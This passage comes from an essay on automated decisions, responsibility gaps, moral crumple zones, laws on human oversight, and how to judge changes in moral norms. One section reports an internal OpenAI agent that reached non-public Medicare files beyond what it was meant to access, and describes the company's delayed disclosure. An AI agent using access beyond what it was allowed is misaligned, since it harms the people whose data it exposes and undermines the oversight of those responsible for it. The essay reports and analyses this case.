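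The models' answers also varied less than people's. Across 14 choices, 17% of human answers went against the majority, while the figure for the models listed ranged from 0.2% to about 6%. The comparison isn't quite fair, since one person who answered the same question 60 times would probably be consistent too. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would put the same question to a single model repeatedly, so its leanings would affect every patient. This is a good reason to worry about using one model everywhere, but it doesn't show that a model is more rigid than an individual doctor.

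To test indecision, the researchers added the option of flipping a coin. People used it in nearly all the scenarios, but most models hardly ever did. Offering the models other ways out, such as saying that both patients deserved the kidney or that they needed more information, made little difference. Although the models rarely declined to choose, their choices weren't always stable. When two patients differed in their number of dependents, several models changed their choice if the researchers reversed only the order of the descriptions.

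After the researchers trained four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions, the best one predicted people's choices correctly 77% of the time, up from 58%. It also learned to choose the coin, but mostly in the wrong cases. The trained models still missed more than three-quarters of the cases where a person was undecided. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

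The official kidney formula also ranks everyone and never flips a coin over a hard case, so decisiveness alone can't be the objection to the models. It matters more who settled the trade-off and whether anyone can inspect it. John Dickerson makes a similar point in *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), remarking that people recognise such ambiguity and deal with it by openly debating the allocation process.

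Matching human answers wouldn't be enough, though. People in the experiments preferred patients with dependents and patients who drank less. The official formula relies mainly on waiting time, with adjustments for distance, child patients and patients whose immune systems are hard to match. It gives no priority to patients for having dependents. A model trained to copy the experimental subjects would bring back some of the preferences that made Scribner's committee unpopular.

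### Conditions that separate the cases

How advanced the software was doesn't explain which institutions behaved well. Robodebt relied on simple division, while the kidney rules are many pages long. Human involvement doesn't explain it either, since Dutch officials examined files by hand and staff at American organisations skipped the list themselves.

A more promising difference is whether anyone checked how the rule would affect real people before it could hurt them. Analysts showed the kidney committees which patients' chances would fall under each proposal. Australian officials could have tested averaging on recipients whose fortnightly earnings they already knew, and counted the false debts. Whiteford later analysed government data for the royal commission and, according to ANU Reporter, concluded that the scheme's inconsistency with long-standing policy should have been obvious from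 the start.

People affected by mistakes also had some power over the kidney rules. Patients, donors and their families must hold at least a quarter of the seats on the board that approves the rules. Grawe's objection helped defeat a proposed national formula, whereas a successful appeal against Robodebt cancelled one debt. Australia may still have this problem. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) describes a government assessment system in which a reviewer can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again. Such a review can correct factual errors but cannot change a faulty rule.

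Institutions also differ in what they gain from a mistake. A false debt counted towards the savings the Australian government had promised, at least until the courts became involved. The transplant network gains nothing by giving a kidney to the wrong person. This difference in incentives may explain more of the contrast between the two cases than public debate does, because the transplant list was bypassed more often once the organisations that collect organs had their own targets, even though the formula was just as public as before.

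Three or four cases can't show which of these conditions matters most, and kidney allocation is an unusual one. Robinson points out that nobody may buy or sell kidneys, so the system depends on donors' trust. Dialysis patients spend about 12 hours a week among medical staff, and some campaigners had a policymaker as their own doctor. Welfare recipients are more scattered, and many voters resent them. Terry Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that Australia's reforms since Robodebt protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

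A benefit office could still borrow the cheapest part of the kidney process. Before sending any letters, it could test the new rule on a thousand past cases with known answers and publish the number of people the rule would wrongly accuse. There is good reason to have somebody else run the test, since a minister who is already counting on the savings may not want to know that number.

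## Who answers for an automated decision?

The royal commission on Robodebt could trace income averaging to people who had chosen it and kept using it. Responsibility is harder to trace when software has learned its rules from data, because even its makers may not be able to predict what it will do. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame.

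### The argument for a gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the premise that it is fair to hold someone responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely between alternatives. An ordinary product's instructions tell the user what it will do, and so transfer control, and with it responsibility for the product's normal operation, from the maker to the user. A man who burns his house down with a candle that works normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects a candle to do that.

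Sometimes nobody is responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle fell into a hole, people would call it an accident and share the cost, as they do through taxes and insurance.

Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that steers itself and learns from the ground it has crossed. If it drives into a hole, the operator can say that he gave no such command. The programmer can say that her algorithm was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. Matthias makes the same point about lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower, one of which leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Such a lift learns by trial and error, so occasional errors are part of how it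 works and not a manufacturing fault.

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and had control over what caused it.
2. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules it acts on after it has left its maker.
3. Neither its maker nor its user can then foresee or control everything it does.
4. When it does harm in a way they couldn't foresee or control, it is unfair to blame either of them.

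Matthias thought that giving up such machines was unrealistic and that society would have to face the gap. Robert Sparrow drew the opposite conclusion about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines a weapon that bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose the wrong targets, and the officer who launched it didn't choose these targets. Nobody can punish the weapon, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, and concludes that armies should not use weapons when nobody is responsible for the deaths they cause.

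Sparrow's reason for ruling out the machine concerns moral blame, but a legal system could adopt a less demanding idea of responsibility. *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009) proposed five criteria for purely legal responsibility, meant to avoid the question of whether machines have minds. But fining a machine with no money or interests of its own would achieve little unless somebody else paid.

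The argument is weakest in its use of the word "foresee". One of Matthias's own examples is a system that looks for lung cancer in rural areas with no senior pathologist. Its designers chose to accept more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. Suppose it wrongly flags 5 in every 100 healthy patients. Anyone can then predict about 50 false alarms in every 1,000 healthy patients, even without knowing which patients will get them.

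Matthias says it would be unjust to blame the programmer for a false alarm if everyone knew the system's limits. That seems right, but mainly because the programmer made a defensible choice. If he had allowed many missed cancers to save money, people could reasonably blame him for the deaths without showing that he foresaw any particular one. A bank that doesn't know which honest applicants its software will refuse is in a similar position. The argument therefore covers only those unexpected harms from learning machines that are of a kind nobody could reasonably have expected or guarded against, and some such harms probably exist.

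### Other ways to hold people responsible

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that Matthias and Sparrow rely on too narrow an idea of responsibility. People hold one another responsible in several ways. They can treat an act as a sign of someone's character, ask for the reasons behind it, or impose a sanction, and they can do one of these without the others. People can also answer for something they did not do, as when a mother apologises and pays for a neighbour's window that her son broke. A machine feels no guilt, but people can still respond to it by correcting it, restricting it or switching it off. This can prevent further harm, which is one purpose of sanctions on people.

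Tigard is right that people can respond to harm in ways other than blame. But a father whose child has died in a crash may receive an explanation, compensation and an assurance that the carmaker has fixed the software, and still want to know whose fault it was. If it was nobody's fault, whether a responsibility gap remains depends on whether blame serves a purpose that these other responses can't.

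In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) agree that responsibility has several forms but think AI can open a gap in each.

| Form of responsibility | What it involves | How AI can open a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for a wrong, because of intention, knowledge or control | An automated car crashes in a way that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
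| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons to other people | A doctor can't tell a patient what her diagnosis rests on |
| Public accountability | Public officials explaining their actions to a public forum | A government relies on a private company's software, which outsiders find hard to examine |
| Active responsibility | Working to prevent harm and to achieve shared goals | Engineers or managers think only about technical benefits |

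They also doubt that learning machines created the problem. Large organisations have long caused harms to which many people each contributed a little, known as "the problem of many hands". A crash may involve a driver, a carmaker, two software companies, data from thousands of other drivers, a standards body and a traffic authority. Someone who wants redress must first find the responsible legal entity among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the claimant must then prove what that entity did, perhaps prove intent, and find a court that will accept the case and can enforce its decision.

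Different gaps need different remedies. Software that explains its output could help the doctor talk to her patient, but it won't make an engineer care about safety. A law that makes carmakers pay for every crash, whether or not they were at fault, would compensate victims without anyone having to explain the crash. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want institutions to pursue "meaningful human control" by designing the whole system of people and technology to fit the relevant human reasons and abilities. At the bank, the software would at least have to respond to what matters in a loan decision, and somebody there would have to understand its limits and know they must answer for it. The proposal is demanding and rather general, but it rightly applies to the bank's organisation as well as its software.

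In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps may be welcome. He considers choices in which every option wrongs or fails somebody, such as which of two patients gets the only ventilator. People can pretend there is no real conflict, accept the choice and live with the guilt, or hand it to someone or something else. Handing it to a machine might remove some of the burden rather than just moving it to another person. Danaher counts this relief in favour of some gaps but doesn't claim that it justifies all of them.

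The relief to the doctor is real, but it may not require a machine. A doctor who follows a publicly agreed formula also has less to reproach herself with, and the people who wrote the formula can still answer for it. There is also a danger that institutions will describe merely unpleasant decisions as tragic. Refusing a loan or dismissing an employee can be painful for the person who does it, but the discomfort sometimes makes them check whether the decision is right.

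### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can instead protect the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame.

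One of her cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control of a plane they were suddenly flying by hand. The pilots made serious mistakes, but airlines had automated so much of the flying that pilots had little practice flying by hand in the conditions in which the autopilot disconnected.

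In a more recent example, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture, including its poor supervision of its drivers, but only the driver was convicted.

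A crumple zone may form because there would otherwise be a gap in responsibility. People who have been harmed want somebody to blame, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, citing Danaher, note that this can strengthen the desire for a scapegoat. The loan officer with forty files to approve by evening could easily become one, because his name is on every refusal. If the software has been treating applicants unfairly, the bank can say that a trained employee reviewed each case. It would be fairer to ask whether he had the time, information and authority to decide differently. If he didn't, the manager who gave him forty files is more to blame than he is.

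### OpenAI before an Australian parliamentary inquiry

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

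OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. It told the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney for both the breach and the company's response to it. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as saying the breach "should not have happened". He also accepted that OpenAI should have told the people affected much sooner. Staff had wanted to understand the facts first, and had treated the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical counterparts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry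 on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company's head, Sam Altman, declined to appear.

Kwon called the breach accidental, and a spokesperson had earlier said that "our models took actions we did not intend", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Matthias predicted almost exactly this defence for makers of learning machines. It doesn't settle whether anyone deserves blame, because somebody at OpenAI decided to give internet access to an agent without the usual safeguards. An investigator would have to find out what the people who made that decision knew in June about how such agents behave. The published accounts of the hearing don't show this, and they don't report anyone accepting personal fault.

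This case fits Tigard's view fairly well. OpenAI couldn't predict its agent's actions, but it still apologised, gave reasons and changed its practice. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that it had told the government of New South Wales about another incident within 48 hours. But all of this depended on OpenAI's decision to send the email. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agrees that the breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered. Nobody can demand reasons for a harm they don't know about. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that notifying the victims was at their discretion, and both said they would welcome a law requiring it.

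No employee became a moral crumple zone (someone blamed for a failure they had little control over), perhaps because nobody had been approving each of the agent's steps. When nobody oversees the machine directly, people may be more likely to blame the company. They may also be less angry than they would be at a human intruder, just as people were less angry about hiring discrimination by algorithms than by humans.

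In November, the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. It plans to introduce a duty to report such incidents and a regulator that can impose penalties, with a bill due in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the review also suggested considering a new criminal offence of "failure to prevent". A company would commit this offence if a model it had developed did something harmful that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent.

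Such an offence would largely avoid Matthias's problem. Prosecutors wouldn't have to show that anyone foresaw what the agent did, only that the company's precautions were inadequate. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". It would be hard to decide which precautions are reasonable for a technology whose makers are still discovering what it does. If companies only had to match what other AI companies do, a careless industry could set itself a low standard.

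The new offence would not apply to what happened in June. The prime minister gave no direct answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a summary of other news reports, says that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Matthias has come to see the problem partly as a problem of power. The Irish Times (2023) reports his view that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

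### Laws that keep a person in the decision

Laws on liability and reporting apply once a machine has done harm. Other laws are meant to ensure that a person takes part in the decision, or at least reconsiders it. If these other laws work, they could preserve a norm that people make the decisions, even where automation is cheaper.

The best-known rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene,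 give their point of view and contest the result. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole. A bank could have an officer click "confirm" on each refusal and claim that the officer made the decision. European regulators have said that human involvement must be meaningful, so the officer must have the authority and ability to change the result. But a refused applicant would find it hard to prove that the officer didn't have both.

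In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed another small gap in responsibility for automated decisions. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22, for which the agency must answer, if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender could say that it had used human judgement, SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing, and the woman would have had nobody to question about the score.

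In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice strengthened the right to an explanation. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles used on her data, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts automated decisions, as a list of conditions under which they are allowed. The proposal would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

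The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on the companies that make and use high-risk systems, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer should be able to understand a system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

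These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force a few days earlier. According to The National Law Review (2026), it postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

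The United Kingdom kept Article 22 of the GDPR after leaving the EU but relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations have generally been free to make significant decisions by machine alone, provided they tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so organisations can less easily avoid these rules by having someone click to confirm the machine's decision.

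The British rules provide much the same safeguards as the European ones, but under the British rules an automated decision stands unless the applicant asks for a review. If a British bank's software refuses 10,000 applicants a year and 1 in 100 asks for a human to reconsider, a person looks at 100 files and the other 9,900 refusals stand. Those who ask are probably more confident and better informed than those who don't. A right that people have to invoke preserves the principle that applicants are owed a human decision, but most applicants don't get one.

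California has concentrated on employment. Its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on automated decisions at work in October 2025, but the state's 2026 ban prevents employers from leaving firing decisions to AI alone. This protects even workers who don't know there is anything they can ask for. Much will depend on how "alone" is interpreted, as it does with "solely" in Europe. To make a decision, a supervisor has to do more than sign a list of names, for example by reading the dismissal recommendation, speaking to the worker and checking the facts.

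By Bicchieri's account, laws like these could help sustain a norm, because people learn from them what others expect and may enforce through punishment. The laws can also sustain a practice that people would otherwise drop for lack of time. But a legislature can't easily stop people from treating a signature as enough "human involvement".

### Whether a human decision is worth a right

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that people should have a right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he argues that the usual reasons for such a right are weaker than they look. Human judges, like machines, make mistakes and can be opaque. People can also take part in an automated process without a human decision-maker if the institution lets them submit evidence and correct their data. An appeal to a human could make matters worse if it brought back prejudices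 that the software had avoided.

Huq suggests that a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" might serve people better than a right to a human one. In the statistical sense, a lending score is well calibrated if its predicted risks match actual default rates, so that about 20 of every 100 applicants given a 20% risk of default go on to default. A regulator could test this across thousands of loans, but testing whether officers have given applicants proper attention is much harder.

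His argument is strong against anyone who values human decisions for their accuracy, and it fits the evidence on bail and insurance. It is less persuasive when people disagree about the aim of the decision. A perfectly calibrated score can't show whether the bank should make allowance for an illness, because that isn't a question of prediction. Some philosophers also think that respect requires a human decision even if a machine's would be more accurate.

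Huq's alternative, a right to a well-calibrated decision, also leaves open who answers when the machine is wrong. A woman with that right could complain if the software fails its tests. If it passes them and is still wrong about her, she needs someone with the power to reconsider her case. So she may have a better claim to a human who can correct the decision than to a human who makes it.

### What human overseers can do

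Even that narrower right depends on people being able to recognise a machine's mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, reviews 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that officials be free to override the software, and some require meaningful human involvement. Green concludes from research on how people use algorithms that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require. They often defer to the software when it is wrong, and their overrides are often wrong too.

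Some of the evidence comes from experiments he ran with the computer scientist Yiling Chen. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), online participants predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their release and whether borrowers would repay their loans. An algorithm's advice made them more accurate, but they generally still did worse than the algorithm alone. They also couldn't tell how accurate they or the algorithm were. An overseer who can't tell when advice is poor has little chance of rejecting it at the right moments. These participants were not professionals, but in the Wisconsin trial, an experienced judge made just as many mistakes with a tool's recommendation as without it.

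Green thinks that oversight policies, which are meant to protect the public, fail to do so and also cause harm. They let officials justify adopting a flawed algorithm by saying that a person will catch its mistakes. When the person doesn't, the policy shifts accountability from the agency's leaders and the software's vendor to a front-line employee, who can become a moral crumple zone.

He therefore wants the agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one for that decision at all and to show evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm as proposed. The public and its representatives would then review the case before the agency could go ahead. This would slow down useful systems along with harmful ones, but the agency would have to provide evidence while the system is still easy to refuse.

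The research Green relies on mostly measures whether people improve a prediction, but oversight can have other purposes. The clerk could unblock Allen's credit card because he told her where he was, which the computer didn't know, not because she was better at predicting fraud. An overseer is likely to be most useful when she can learn something that isn't in the file, and least useful when she has only the software's data and a few seconds to disagree with it. A law could distinguish these two kinds of oversight by requiring a reviewer to speak to the applicant, or at least read what she has written, before confirming a refusal.

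The bank could also test its officers' oversight by slipping 50 files with known errors into their ordinary work and counting how many they catch. If they caught 45, the bank would have good evidence that its oversight works for errors of that kind. If they caught ten, the managers would know that four in five such errors get through, and they could no longer say that nobody had foreseen the next one.

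## How to judge whether a change in norms is progress or loss

A legal right to a human decision may not last if voters stop caring about it. Imagine a benefit office where a caseworker used to hear each applicant before refusing them. Applicants waited ten weeks for an answer, and the office wrongly refused 60 of every 1,000. It then gave the decisions to software, which answers within a day and wrongly refuses 40 of every 1,000, but no person hears the applicants any more. Twenty years later, hardly anyone objects, including the applicants, and most people would find it odd to ask for a hearing about a calculation.

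The figures are invented, and they favour the software so that the example is about the hearing itself. Social morality has clearly changed, but whether it has improved depends partly on what makes a norm right, if anything does.

### What could make the new norm better

A moral realist thinks that some moral statements are true regardless of what anyone believes. If officials owe applicants a hearing, they still owe it when nobody asks for one, and everyone in the example is mistaken. But a realist could also say that the earlier society overrated hearings. Perhaps officials only ever had a duty to take reasonable care over refusals, and a hearing was the best way to take that care until the software arrived.

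A moral realist has difficulty finding out whether a change in norms is progress or loss. Nobody can compare a norm directly with the moral truth, so the realist has to rely on moral judgements, which are what changed. People before the software was introduced thought hearings were obviously necessary, and people afterwards think they are obviously pointless, so feeling sure doesn't show who is right.

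A constructivist thinks the right norms are those people would agree on under suitable conditions. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, given the burdens the alternatives would put on others. An eligible applicant who can't tell anyone about the software's mistake has a serious complaint, and so does one who runs out of money during a ten-week wait.

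The office may not have to choose between them. If it gets 1,000 applications a month and the software refuses 300, spending half an hour with each refused applicant would take a caseworker 150 hours, about one full-time job. The other 700 would still get their money at once. Taxpayers could hardly call one salary an unreasonable burden, so on Scanlon's test the new norm looks worse than this alternative, even if it is better than the old norm.

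Constructivists have trouble specifying the conditions for agreement. People who grew up with the software may not feel that being unheard is a burden, so they might agree to a principle their grandparents would have rejected. Constructivists have to say whose sense of a burden counts, which is hard to do without relying on a moral view that the agreement was supposed to supply.

A relativist thinks moral judgements are right or wrong only by the standards of some society. On this view, refusing an applicant without hearing them was wrong by the old standards and is acceptable by the new ones, and no neutral standard exists for choosing between them. A relativist can still oppose the change today, by today's standards, and can criticise the future office if it breaks its own. But she has trouble explaining progress, because nearly every change will look like an improvement to the people who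 made it. She also has to say whose standards count if officials and applicants disagree.

Swierstra writes that most ethicists ignore moral change because they think admitting it would mean accepting relativism. He mentions Kant's objection that if morality could change, people could justly condemn someone today for what was his duty yesterday. This objection is a good reason not to blame a clerk who grew up with the software, but people can judge a norm to be worse without blaming everyone who followed it.

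Bauer and Hermann (2022), in *Technomoral Resilience as a Goal of Moral Education*, take a position between realism and relativism. They reject moral truths that are entirely independent of people's attitudes, but they also deny that believing something is right makes it right. They think all human societies share some rules, such as prohibitions on murder and lying, but differ over whom the rules protect and what counts as obeying them. Ifugao law in the Philippines, for instance, did not ban killing strangers. Similarly, a duty to treat applicants fairly might last while people's idea of fair treatment changed. But they also see no sharp line between a change in what people accept and a change in what is right, which makes it harder to say that a long-settled practice has gone wrong.

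### Whether the change solves a problem

People who disagree about all this may still agree on a test. In *Moral Progress* (2021), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that people can make progress without knowing where they are heading, by solving the problems they face. Medicine advances this way, although doctors have no agreed picture of perfect health. For Kitcher, a situation is a moral problem if people would judge it to be one in an ideal conversation, in which everyone affected took part, used the best available information, and looked for an outcome they could all live with.

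The ten-week wait and the 60 wrong refusals were both problems by this test, so the software brought some progress. Accepting that no person hears the applicants is a further change. It mainly spares the office the work of listening to them, and it's much less clear what problem it solves for the applicants.

Kitcher thinks past injustices such as slavery lasted so long partly because the people with power ignored the complaints of those without it. He wants societies to seek out complaints and examine them instead of waiting for a protest. An office that doesn't listen to complaints gives up one way of discovering new problems. An audit could find the 40 wrong refusals if the auditor knew what kind of mistake to look for, but an applicant might describe a kind that nobody had thought of.

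Kitcher's ideal conversation never takes place, so somebody has to guess how it would go. The office's managers might sincerely guess that applicants would choose speed, and without hearings they would have little chance of finding out if they were wrong.

The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi also looks at how a change happens, and regards moral progress as a process of learning from experience that blocks certain kinds of regression. She avoids listing particular improvements because such lists have often served colonial thinking. *Trust the Process* (2025), a critique of her book, replies that identifying cases of progress is not inherently objectionable. The benefit office example gives some support to both sides. An office that can't learn from its applicants has a problem whatever its present norms are, but 20 fewer wrong refusals are an improvement even if the office achieved them by luck.

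### Whether people lose standing

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell distinguish several kinds of moral progress in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). People may come to condemn something they used to tolerate, such as sexual harassment, or stop condemning something harmless, such as sex before marriage. Above all, they may extend equal moral standing to people they used to exclude. They can also regress and lose any of these gains.

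When people stop condemning refusals made without a hearing, this is progress only if such refusals were never really wrong. Classifying the change as an end to condemnation therefore can't settle whether it is progress, but it does suggest looking at what the hearing was for. An office could reasonably drop a hearing that only collected facts once it had a better way to collect them, but dropping it lowers the applicant's standing if it also showed that officials had to answer to her.

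One useful sign is whether some people still get a hearing when others don't. Suppose a company that disputes its tax bill can still meet an official, but a disabled man whose benefits claim was refused by software can't. Then society still sees a point in hearings but has decided that some people can do without them, which would be regression under Buchanan and Powell's emphasis on equal standing. If the company can't get a hearing either, the change isn't regression on this ground, although it may still hurt people on benefits most.

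To explain regression, Buchanan and Powell propose that people include outsiders more readily when they feel secure, and less readily when they face scarcity, disease or conflict, or when propaganda persuades them that they do. On this theory, the new norm would be more worrying if people had accepted it during budget cuts and a campaign against fraud, as in the Netherlands, than if they had accepted it while they trusted claimants. But the theory is mainly about hostility to outsiders, and a society could stop hearing applicants without being hostile to them.

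Such tests can also become circular, because a society that judges its new norms by those same norms will probably approve of them. In *Moral Progress*, Lumer (2025) tries to avoid this circularity by treating ethical progress as a gain in knowledge based on prudential desirability, which is roughly what is good for a person from her own point of view. The applicants' own point of view would then matter a great deal, but the software may have changed it too.

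### Acceptance by people who have no alternative

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which people form, usually without noticing, because something is out of reach. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that very deprived people may report being content because they have learned to expect little. Applicants who can't have a hearing may likewise have stopped wanting one. If so, their contentment is weak evidence that the new norm is good.

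Swierstra describes a similar fear among twentieth-century critics of technology, who thought that people enslaved by technology would be least likely to rebel if they were happy. He thinks such fears are exaggerated, but he also criticizes the "argument of habituation", which promoters of a technology use to assure people that morals will adapt to whatever can't be stopped. He says that promoters who argue this way acknowledge that morality changes, but only by denying that it has any power of its own.

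Not every adjustment is suspect, though. Few people still want an operator to connect their phone calls, and nobody sees this as a sign of oppression. The earlier wish for a hearing may also have been adaptive, since applicants had no other way to get a mistake corrected. An official who told contented applicants that they didn't know what they really wanted would also be refusing to listen to them.

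The office could learn more by giving people the alternative. For a year, it could offer a free hearing to a randomly chosen half of the applicants it refused, and then ask all of them whether such hearings should be compulsory. Suppose 70% of those without the offer said no. A similar figure among those with the offer would suggest that people weren't accepting the lack of hearings just because they had no choice. If only 40% of those with the offer said no, much of the acceptance had depended on having no choice. People tend to grow attached to what they have been given, so the researchers should also ask for reasons. If an applicant values hearings because a caseworker found her missing payslip, her view rests on something she learned about them.

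### A norm that was convenient for somebody

A historian might find that people accepted refusals without a hearing because hearings cost money, officials stopped mentioning them and the software company advertised against them. None of these causes depends on whether such refusals are fair, so people would probably have accepted them even if they were unfair. Their acceptance is therefore no reason to think the norm is right. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Sharon Street used one against moral realism in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argued that evolution shaped people's values in ways that helped their ancestors reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if those values matched moral truths that exist independently of anyone's attitudes.

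A debunking argument removes a reason to believe in a norm, but it doesn't show that the norm is wrong. Its force also depends on whom the norm suited. If people accepted the software because it let applicants eat that week instead of waiting until the spring, the convenience was itself a moral reason to accept it. The argument is much stronger if the software was convenient only for the owner.

Defenders of the new norm can reply that older norms have unflattering origins too. The demand for organs influenced the criteria for brain death, and Weber thought that capitalism needed officials whose decisions businesses could predict. Hearings may have lasted partly because they gave caseworkers jobs and some power over applicants. If such origins discredited a norm, they would discredit both the old norm and the new one, leaving no grounds to prefer either.

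This reply is right about how norms originate, but what happens to them afterwards also matters. The norm that officials should hear people before deciding against them has had powerful opponents, including governments that lost court cases because they had ignored it. These opponents were able to argue against it, and in many countries it survived. The new norm has faced no such test if the people with most reason to object had nowhere to do so. The philosopher Bernard Williams held that people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if it was produced by the coercive power being justified. A benefit office controls the alternatives and most of the information, though it doesn't force anyone to approve of it. If applicants learned how they had come to accept the norm and still accepted it, the debunking argument would be much weaker.

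### Technomoral resilience

These tests help people judge a change in norms, but they don't help a nurse or a caseworker live through one. For that, Swierstra proposed "moral resilience", an attitude that is both robust and flexible. He noticed that promoters of a new technology usually say it will serve existing values, while opponents say it threatens them. Both judge the technology by current morality and hardly consider whether that morality should change. In the Dutch debate about the shortage of donor organs, people proposed new technology, such as artificial organs, and new norms, such as treating everyone as a donor unless they object. Swierstra wants people to consider both kinds of solution.

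Bauer and Hermann developed this into the concept of "technomoral resilience". A person is resilient in this sense if she can cope with the moral disturbance a technology causes without losing her identity as a moral agent. A practice is resilient if it settles after a disturbance into a new form that still helps people deal with one another and flourish.

Bauer and Hermann's main example is robots in the care of old people, which may lift patients, connect them with their families, or keep them company. They cite a finding that over 80% of Danish care institutions use PARO, a robot that serves as an artificial therapy animal. They expect such robots to change what people mean by good care, which many now believe only a human can give. Robots may also change who is responsible for what, and how carers see themselves. A nurse who once felt solely responsible for a patient's wellbeing may feel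 lost when sharing that responsibility with a machine.

Bauer and Hermann imagine a nurse whose workplace introduces a lifting robot. She gives it a task, watches how the patient responds, and adjusts the task, rather than quitting, refusing to use the robot or embracing it uncritically. She and the other nurses discuss with patients how it affects trust and privacy. Lifting someone can build trust, so if the robot does the lifting, the nurses need to find another way to build it. A patient with the same resilience would say which jobs she still wants a person to do. Bauer and Hermann think schools and nursing courses could prepare people for this with imagined scenarios, serious video games and practice in giving reasons.

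A caseworker could treat the benefit software in the same way. She might let it approve claims, but speak to people herself before it refused them, and note what she learned. After a few months, she would better understand what the hearings had been for.

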